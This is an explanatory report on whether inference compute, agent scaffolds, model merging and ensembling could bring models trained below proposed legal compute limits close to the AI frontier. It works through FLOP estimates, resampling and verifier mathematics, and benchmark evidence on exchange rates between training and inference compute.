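# Can inference compute, agent scaffolds and model merging bring AI models trained below a legal compute limit close to the frontier?

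## Background: training limits and what a developer can still do below them

A training limit is a legal ceiling on the computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Researchers and legislators have turned to such limits because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and because a very large run needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Since the limit applies to training, the owner of a finished model can still get better results by letting it work longer on each problem, giving it software tools, merging its parameters with those of a related model, or pooling its answers with those of other models. How much these methods add matters most for proposals that would reserve the largest training runs for a single international project. Other developers would then have to approach the frontier (the best performance any AI system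 has reached at a given date) without a frontier-sized run.

### Why one project might hold the largest runs

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out such a scheme in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he describes as work in progress. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He bases the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found it with countries the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build the models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Its members would ban all frontier training outside it.

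MacAskill's main argument for a monopoly is that it would give the developer time to pause and check its work, which is hard to do with rivals close behind. He thinks pauses of just a few months would be very valuable once AI begins to speed up AI research. A monopolist could also hold back the most dangerous uses and more easily protect its models from theft. He lists concentration of power and weaker innovation among the drawbacks. The argument depends on the project keeping a substantial lead. If outsiders could get near the frontier by using smaller models cleverly, the project would have less time to pause than its founders expected.

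Countries that do not join but agree not to train frontier models would be "in good standing". They would get a share of the equity, the right to trade in AI products, and cheap but restricted access to the project's models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without holding a copy of it. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips, such as Nvidia's H100, only among the benefits of full members. So a firm in a non-member country could pay to use the best model in the world, on the project's terms, but might struggle to get the hardware to run a rival model at scale. Improving a smaller model matters most to a firm that wants to do something the restricted access does not allow.

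### How to measure a training run

The unit in these rules is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs in a training run. A common estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, N counts only the parameters used for each token.

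*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the figure in the database of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Such counts usually cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, for instance, excludes from "training compute" the experiments that a laboratory runs beforehand, which can cost more than the final run.

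Regulators would rather limit dangerous capability directly, but nobody can measure a model's capability before it is trained. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, and an inspector can check that figure against the chips. Training compute also correlates fairly well with benchmark scores. Epoch AI has used benchmark scores alone to estimate the training compute of some models for which it was undisclosed. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

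The correlation between training compute and capability is weaker when models come from different dates or use different training methods. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, was trained with 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP and scores 113. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, was trained with 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP and scores 131. Better data and methods over those 17 months added 18 points at almost the same compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 also outscored GPT-4.5 by 12 points with about a sixth of the training compute. Compute figures for closed models like these are rough. An older Epoch AI list puts GPT-4.5's compute at a sixth of the newer estimate, which would erase the difference in compute between the two models.

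### Where the line falls

MacAskill's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. A member could train above it only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the new model would not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which developers may still train models but have extra duties.

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, proposes a far lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports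 the team's third limit, a ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant or specialist. By the rule of thumb, 10²³ FLOP would be enough to fine-tune Kimi K2 on about half a trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the number used in its initial training.

The MIRI team proposes a halt and rejects a joint development project as too dangerous. Its plan still belongs in the comparison because its limits are the most restrictive anyone has worked out in detail, and a joint project could apply them to outsiders. The plan would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about nine days and 10²⁴ in about two and a half years.

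Whether a model counts as "sub-threshold" therefore depends on which threshold applies. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models together, which anyone can download, run and modify. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, is under all of these limits. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, was trained with about nine times as much compute and is well over the MIRI team's limit but well under the EU's.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP), as estimated by Epoch AI | Under 10²⁴ (MIRI team)? | Under 10²⁵ (EU)? |
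|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 5.5 × 10²³ | yes | yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | no | yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | no | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | no | yes, barely |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | no | no |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is three per cent below the EU line of 10²⁵ FLOP, a margin smaller than the likely error in the estimate. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may have crossed the line. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, and a commenter on the essay *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* puts the active number at 104 billion. With that many active parameters, a training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Kimi K2 was trained on.

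Plenty of developers still work below the lowest ban. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on 10.5 trillion tokens each, which works out to roughly 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the dense model and 2.4 × 10²³ for the mixture of experts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with about 3 billion active parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The highest limit, MacAskill's 10²⁷ FLOP, would hardly have constrained anyone so far. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest runs would double from Grok 4's level and pass 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly five months.

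A low compute limit would also prohibit training some weak models. Llama 3.1-8B took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is over the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It scores 16 points below Phi-4, which would be legal to train. Scher and colleagues accept that models at a fixed compute level will keep improving, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms. Their ban on large runs covers new training, but people could keep using existing AI systems, so an outsider might well start from a public model that nobody could lawfully train again. How the various rules treat fine-tuning and merging such models is less settled.

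### Four ways to improve a finished model

Open-model developers already have practice improving models without making them much larger. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* relays Moonshot's view that over the past two years these developers progressed quickly on inference, reinforcement learning and long agent runs but barely increased the size of the underlying models.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model. The simplest way to use more of it is to have the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as OpenAI's "reasoning" models have done since late 2024. Another is to generate many answers to the same question and keep the best, which works only with a verifier, meaning a test, a program or another model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which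 training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Ruiloba Portilla cites a tenfold gain for reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests, though part of that comes from training the models to reason. The extra computation is repeated on every use, so heavy inference takes little compute for one hard problem but a great deal for a mass product. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a million-token answer from gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, takes around 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some 480 million answers of that length would take as much compute as the model's training run.

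A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. A model asked to fix a bug can only propose a change on its own, but in a scaffold it can search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The scaffold can also save notes between attempts, so that progress isn't lost when the work exceeds the model's memory. None of this changes the model's parameters. A good scaffold gives the model information and feedback it would otherwise lack, but it usually uses more inference compute too, so experimenters have trouble separating the benefit of the information and feedback from that of the extra compute.

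Merging combines the parameters of several models into one without retraining. In one common form, task arithmetic, an engineer takes a base model θ₀ and several specialists θ₁, θ₂ and so on that other people have fine-tuned from it, subtracts the base from each specialist, scales the differences by a factor λ, and adds them back to the base: θ = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + …]. The models must have identical shapes and normally share a common ancestor. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies task arithmetic to the smallest model in its family, which has 0.9 billion parameters. The developers trained one expert in following instructions and another in science and engineering from the same checkpoint, merged them, and then refined the result by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of others. Merging takes only a few operations per parameter, too few to matter under any training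 limit, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the models it combines.

Developers can also use several models together without merging them. In ensembling, they take a vote among the models' answers, pick the best one, or have one model rewrite the drafts into a single reply. They can also have one model, an orchestrator, assign parts of the task to the others. Routing uses less compute because it sends each question only to the model most likely to handle it well. The system in *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) routes among a pool that includes versions of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, all open models trained with between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates. Unlike merging, these methods work across models with different architectures and origins. Systems that rewrite answers or divide the work can sometimes solve a problem that every model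 in the pool gets wrong, but systems that only select among answers cannot.

### What "approaching the frontier" can mean

The least demanding claim is that a developer below the compute limit can match last year's frontier, and this has already happened more than once. Phi-4, trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 131 on the Epoch index. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126 and took more than twenty times the compute. The error ranges overlap, so it is safer to say that Phi-4 matched GPT-4 than that it beat it. Kimi K2.5, trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 148 in January 2026, about the same as OpenAI's o3 of April 2025. This catching up matters for misuse because the harmful help a frontier model could give one year becomes more widely available the next. Much of it comes from better data and training methods, so an agreement that slowed research on those would also slow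 the catching up.

A stronger claim is that an outsider can match today's frontier on some tasks. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, written within days of the release, reports that K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for building web interfaces, ahead of Fable 5, and did very well on a legal benchmark. The same essay estimates that K3 is at least four months behind the closed frontier overall, and probably six, and says that open models are weaker on long tasks than on short ones. According to the essay, Moonshot also ran its benchmarks at maximum effort, typically using far more tokens than Fable did on similar tests. Part of K3's performance therefore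 came from inference compute.

The hardest standard is to match the frontier in all areas while the licensed project uses all the same methods. Suppose the project trains with compute C and multiplies its value by g through better inference, scaffolds and other methods, while the outsider trains with compute c and multiplies its value by h. The project's effective advantage is then (C × g) / (c × h). If the outsider trains with 10²⁴ FLOP and the project's run is the size of Grok 4's, C/c is 500. A tenfold gain for the outsider alone cuts the advantage to 50, but it returns to 500 if the project makes the same gain. Under MacAskill's ceiling, with the project training at ten times the limit, the advantage starts at 10, and a tenfold gain for the outsider would eliminate it if the project didn't use these methods.

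Any well-funded project would soon use these methods too. An outsider could then gain ground only if the methods helped weaker models more than strong ones, or if the stronger system had little left to improve on the tasks that mattered. If larger models get more out of each extra token or tool, the same methods would widen the gap. But under a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, no licensed project would be pulling ahead, so an outsider with a good scaffold and enough chips would be trying to catch up with a frontier that had largely stopped advancing.

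## Theory: how inference compute can stand in for training compute, and where it stops

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A developer can spend extra inference compute on longer reasoning in a single attempt (sequential scaling) or on many separate attempts (parallel scaling). Separate attempts can run on many chips at once. A single chain of reasoning is slower because each token depends on the ones before it, and in standard language models the compute needed for a very long chain grows with the square of its length.

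On some problems, no practical number of short attempts can replace a long one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a puzzle in which a model is given a list of links between points and must find which of two endpoints connects to a given start. They analysed a simplified solver that finds one point's neighbours at each step. If the solver can take fewer than about half the steps along the path, it does no better than chance. On a harder version with many forks, a solver with about a third fewer steps than it needs does only slightly better than chance. The number of short attempts needed to make up for the missing steps by voting then grows exponentially with the number of forks.

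Tests on language models mostly agree. In *L1* (2025), voting among several answers was almost always worse than longer reasoning that used the same number of tokens, though voting still improved some models by more than 10%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks with long sequences of dependent steps. But while any model can make repeated attempts, a model has to learn to use a long chain of reasoning well, mostly through reinforcement learning after its initial training.

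### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of being right, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one right answer and 500 attempts give 99%. When p is small, a tenfold drop in p requires about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. A 50% chance takes about 70 attempts at p = 1% and about 7,000 at p = 0.01%, and no number of attempts is enough if p is zero.

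*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated attempts helped some small models but not others. It gave each model up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight Pythia models solved none, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

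The formula works for a single problem but gives the wrong result if p is an average over many problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, on which Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Extra attempts add little on the easy problems, and the hard ones need a great many.

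For this reason, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right attempt) tends to rise slowly over a very wide range of attempt counts. For the same Llama model on MATH, Brown and colleagues measured coverage of 83% with 100 attempts and 98% with 10,000. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since the benchmark checks only the final answer. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that was right on 0.27% of single attempts, reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts.

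### Picking out the right answer

Coverage helps a user only if a verifier can find the right attempt. Suppose it accepts a share τ of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. Each attempt then produces an accepted right answer with probability τp and an accepted wrong answer with probability f(1 − p). The chance that an accepted answer is right is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. If p is 1% and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right about 17% of the time (0.01 / 0.0595). Iyengar proves that if a system submits a random accepted answer, its success rate is this ceiling multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. With ten attempts, the system in the example succeeds 7.7% of the time, compared with 9.6% with a perfect verifier. By 100 attempts, it has reached its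 ceiling. A stronger model that solves the problem one time in five would do better with a single attempt and no verifier.

Harder problems also need more accurate verifiers. When p is small and the verifier accepts every right answer, the ceiling is roughly p / (p + f), so accepted answers are mostly right only if f is smaller than p. A test that accepts one wrong program in a thousand gives a ceiling of 91% for a problem the model solves in 1% of attempts, but only about 1% for a problem it solves once in 100,000 attempts.

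Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) did the original study of this limit, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models of varying strength write solutions to two sets of short programming problems, used the original tests as the verifier, and then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. Programs from weaker models that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the hidden ones. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o's first attempts were correct more often than these models' accepted programs. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests.

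Iyengar's results seem to show the opposite. On one of the same benchmarks, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. If 10% of the weak model's programs and 90% of the strong model's were correct, about 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

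The harm from accepting wrong answers can also limit how many attempts are worth making. When Stroebl and colleagues treated the harm of accepting a wrong program as four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even with no penalty for computation. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, so later attempts go to hard problems, on which an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

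### Why the kind of task matters

Formal mathematics comes closest to the ideal case. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so f is practically zero, and more attempts can keep helping with any theorem the model has some chance of proving. If the checker sometimes rejects a valid proof or runs out of time, the developer can generate more attempts. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

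Software with tests is an intermediate case. Brown and colleagues used the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from public software projects. The share of bugs with at least one fix that passed the tests rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. But they selected fixes with the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer facing a new bug would not have. Those tests also gave inconsistent results on the same program for 11.3% of the problems. A developer behind the frontier would need to write good tests before gaining as much from repeated attempts.

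Without a checker or a test, developers usually use a vote or another model acting as judge. A vote picks the most common answer, so it cannot pick out a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. While the share of MATH problems with at least one right answer among the attempts rose from 83% to 98%, the best result from voting or a scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Judges often accept wrong answers. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 MATH problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of right answers but also 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, an accepted answer to a problem with p = 1% would be right less than 2% of the time. Adding more judges did not help, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, taking the majority of nine verdicts helped by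 up to 4.8 percentage points.

Open-ended work, such as writing a business plan or choosing a research direction, is even harder to judge, because competent people may disagree about the best answer and the consequences may take months to appear. Repeated attempts are therefore likely to help an outsider most in formal mathematics and well-tested code, and much less where judging an answer takes as much skill as producing it.

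### The trade-off between training and inference

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI tried to estimate how much training compute each inference technique could replace. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates in orders of magnitude; this report converts them to factors.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute |
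|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller or larger model on more or less data | 16× | 5× |
| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Repeated attempts, cheap verification | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Repeated attempts, expensive verification | 10× | 28× |

Their rule of thumb is that each technique can cut training compute by about one order of magnitude if inference compute rises by somewhat more than one. Ruiloba Portilla puts the rise in inference compute at one to two orders of magnitude and finds a similar rate in newer data. Developers can often combine techniques to extend the range of this tradeoff. The estimates predate reasoning models, so they provide little evidence about long chains of thought.

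The trade-off is easiest to see on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A curve joins the combinations that reach the same capability. In the middle, the curve slopes downwards because a developer can use less training compute and more inference compute, or the reverse. It bends at both ends, so it is roughly L-shaped.

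On the left, where training compute is low, the curve turns almost straight up. Extra inference compute achieves almost nothing there, because the model has no realistic chance of solving some of the problems or because the verifier's errors already limit its results. Long reasoning also runs out of useful steps, and a model that lacks a necessary fact or skill may repeat its mistakes. On the right, the curve flattens because even a heavily trained model must do some computation to read a question and write an answer. Developers can reduce the compute needed for each answer by training a smaller model on more data, but a model that is too small cannot learn everything in the data. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that the smallest workable model is around 30% of the size that makes the best use of a given amount of training compute.

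The bend on the left matters most to an excluded developer. A training limit caps how far right the developer can go on the chart, so they can improve a given model only by moving up. The curves for some levels of capability may never extend far enough left to reach that limit.

### Ord's argument against training limits, and its other side

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that inference scaling could undermine rules based on training compute. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. A model that was exactly at the lowest proposed ban would then perform like one at the highest. An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests the arithmetic behind such examples:

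effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

Increasing inference compute by four orders of magnitude counts as 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, which raises the model's effective training compute from 10²⁴ to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The weak point is the assumption that the exchange rate holds over such a long range. In Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, the only technique that can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute is making repeated attempts at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that takes a million times more inference compute, not 10,000 times. A combination of techniques might do better. Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau but thinks developers are quickly finding ways to raise it. As evidence, he notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's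 smallest reasoning model at the time, but a comparison of two different models doesn't show that one model can improve over the whole range. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every period he examined, though newer models could use more tokens before their performance levelled off. A jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP therefore seems possible for some tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, but unlikely across all tasks.

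Ord also makes a point in favour of training limits. If a model needs enormous amounts of inference compute to perform well, having its weights is worth less, because the user still has to pay for every answer. Open-weight and stolen models would therefore matter less than if all their ability came from training.

The model gpt-oss-20b, whose training compute is under all the proposed limits, has 3.6 billion active parameters, so a thousand-token answer takes about 7 × 10¹² FLOP. A service answering ten million questions a day would need roughly one H100-class chip running at the speed assumed earlier for training. If every question took 10,000 times as much compute, the service would need about 10,000 chips and would use more compute each day than it took to train the model. Real services would need more chips, because chips rarely run at that speed when generating text.

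But the same calculation for a single question gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which 16 such chips could perform in about a minute even at a tenth of that speed. Ord notes that heavy inference stays affordable for a few important tasks, such as seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon. In those cases, inference scaling increases the number of models that could be dangerous. Such a user may find it harder to check the answers reliably than to get the chips.

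In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that the high cost may be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of achieving a given score on one broad index of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, with wide variation. At that rate, an answer that costs 10,000 times the normal price would fall to the normal price in a little over two years. But part of the decline comes from newly trained models, and an agreement that restricted training and research would slow it.

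### If the licensed project uses the same methods

If both sides gain equally, the project's relative advantage doesn't change. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyses what happens when training becomes cheaper and more efficient for every developer. Each improvement has an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which raises the level each developer can reach. If everyone gets the same improvements, existing capabilities spread while the largest investors keep their lead and discover new capabilities first. Inference methods differ from training efficiency, but the same reasoning applies as long as both sides can use them equally well.

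Under the 0.7 rule, multiplying inference compute by 10,000 has the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 630. That would offset even a 500-fold advantage in training compute, but only if the project with that advantage did not also scale up its inference compute by 10,000.

Brown and colleagues found that models of the same family gained about equally from more attempts. On a logarithmic scale, their coverage curves had similar slopes but different starting points. If a weaker model needed 30 times as many attempts as a stronger one to reach one level of coverage, it would also need about 30 times as many to reach the next.

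The project can probably use more inference compute than the outsider, which would widen the gap. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that a shortage of compute makes it harder both to train models and to serve users. If the project multiplied its inference compute by 100 and the outsider by only 10, the 500-fold advantage would grow to about 2,500-fold. The advantage would also grow if larger models made better use of each extra token, as Ruiloba Portilla found on some of the harder benchmarks.

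The gap narrows if the project leaves some methods unused, which might happen if it holds its model back from certain tasks for safety reasons. An outsider could then spend heavily on those tasks and overtake what the project offers its customers, while remaining behind what the project could do internally.

### Tasks with a maximum score

On tasks with a natural ceiling, the gap can close even when both sides use the same methods. Suppose the outsider's model solves a problem on 1% of attempts and the project's model on 10%. The table gives each side's chance of submitting a correct answer, first with a perfect verifier and then with one that accepts every correct answer and 5% of incorrect ones.

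| Attempts by each side | Outsider, perfect verifier | Project, perfect verifier | Outsider, imperfect verifier | Project, imperfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% | 7.7% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 16.8% | 69.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 16.8% | 69.0% |

With a perfect verifier, the gap grows from 9 percentage points to more than 55 as the number of attempts increases, and then almost disappears. The same two models could therefore seem to be diverging or converging, depending on how many attempts an experimenter allowed. With the imperfect verifier, the gap settles at 52 points, because a maximum score closes the gap only if the weaker model can reach it.

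*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns to compute will bring developers with small budgets close to the best models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which has three of the same authors, shows that this depends on how performance is measured. It compares a developer with a constant budget with one whose budget grows exponentially, while both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. On any measure with a maximum, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without a maximum, assuming reasonably smooth growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

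The same ability can fall on either side of this line. Fogelson and colleagues describe two engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and cares about the share of those short tasks it gets right, which cannot exceed 100%. The other cares about how long the agent can work alone, which has no obvious maximum. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one, but the second will keep seeing a difference. Reliability is similar. A model that succeeds 99% of the time is less than one percentage point behind one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, but it fails ten times as often. That may not matter in a homework helper, but it matters a great deal in an agent that has to complete a thousand steps without an error.

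A legal training limit makes convergence harder than in this theory. A developer with a constant budget can buy more computation each year as chips improve, but a developer under a fixed FLOP limit can't use it for a larger training run. That developer's models can still improve through better algorithms and data, and cheaper chips make heavy inference more affordable. If an agreement also restricted research into algorithms, as the MIRI team proposes, the developer would depend largely on inference and other changes to finished models, and its models would stop improving when those methods plateaued.

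A small gap can also matter where AI systems compete directly, as they may in trading or law. Pilz and colleagues point out that the best system in such fields can take most of the reward even if its lead is slight. An outsider's model could pass the same fixed test as the project's model and still lose to it most of the time.

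## Measurements of what more inference compute buys

### Public benchmark runs sorted by training compute

The broadest attempt to measure how much inference compute can substitute for training compute is an August 2026 analysis that Ruiloba Portilla wrote during a fellowship with the MIRI team. He matched published results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main charts cover four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents.

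For each benchmark, he divided the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Scores rose with the number of tokens at first, then levelled off or fell. When he split the runs by half-year of release, the same pattern appeared in every period. When he split them by training compute, the models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens.

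Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off. But the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens did not grow steadily over time, and on AIME it shrank. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the best score.

The exchange rate between training compute and inference comes from GPQA Diamond. Ruiloba Portilla looked up how many tokens the models in each band of training compute needed to score 70%. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, a factor of 25. But 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. According to his appendix, the 1.4 comes from these same token counts,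 so 1.2 fits his data better.

The difference between the two rates matters little for a tenfold gap in training compute, but it compounds over larger gaps. The lowest ban (10²⁴ FLOP) and MacAskill's ceiling (10²⁷ FLOP) are a thousandfold apart. At the lower rate, a model at the ban would need about 3,000 times (14.4³) as many tokens as a model at the ceiling to get the same score, and at the higher rate it would need about 16,000 times as many.

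The plateau makes both figures unreliable. They apply a rate measured over one order of magnitude three times in a row, which assumes that the weaker model keeps improving throughout. The token counts are totals for a run of the whole 198-question benchmark. If the models answered each question once, they used about 560 and 8,000 tokens per question, both ordinary lengths. Starting from 560 tokens, closing a thousandfold gap would take 1.7 million to 9 million tokens per question. Models rarely write answers anywhere near that long, and the curves flatten within the range of lengths they do write.

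The rate is also uncertain over a single order of magnitude. Each band of training compute spans a factor of about three, so two models from bands one order apart could differ in training compute by a factor of three to thirty. The comparison is also between different models, rather than one model using increasing numbers of tokens. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that writes long answers and scores 70% is probably a recent reasoning model, with better data and training methods than older models of its size. Those improvements may account for some of the apparent benefit of using more tokens.

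Token counts are also a poor measure of inference compute, because a smaller model needs fewer operations per token. If developers scale model size and training data in equal proportion, a tenfold difference in training compute gives about a 3.2-fold difference in model size. The smaller model can then generate 14.4 times as many tokens with only about 4.5 times the FLOP. For a thousandfold gap, 3,000 to 16,000 times the tokens would take roughly 95 to 500 times the FLOP. Real models don't always differ this much in size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so the smaller model needs almost as much compute per token.

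Ruiloba Portilla considers scarce data the main weakness of his analysis. Few public runs remain in each group after he sorts them by training compute, tokens and release date together. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate, with errors large enough to change the exchange rate. The benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics questions with checkable answers. He also leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, the one technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson estimated a thousandfold reduction in training compute. The plateau he found therefore applies to single answers, and a developer with a good verifier could exceed it by sampling many answers and filtering them.

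### Two models from one developer

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because they share a developer and release date. Users can set the models' reasoning effort, and Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget.

Which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, a tenfold increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as harder, though the pattern isn't exact. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model can already handle the easier problems well.

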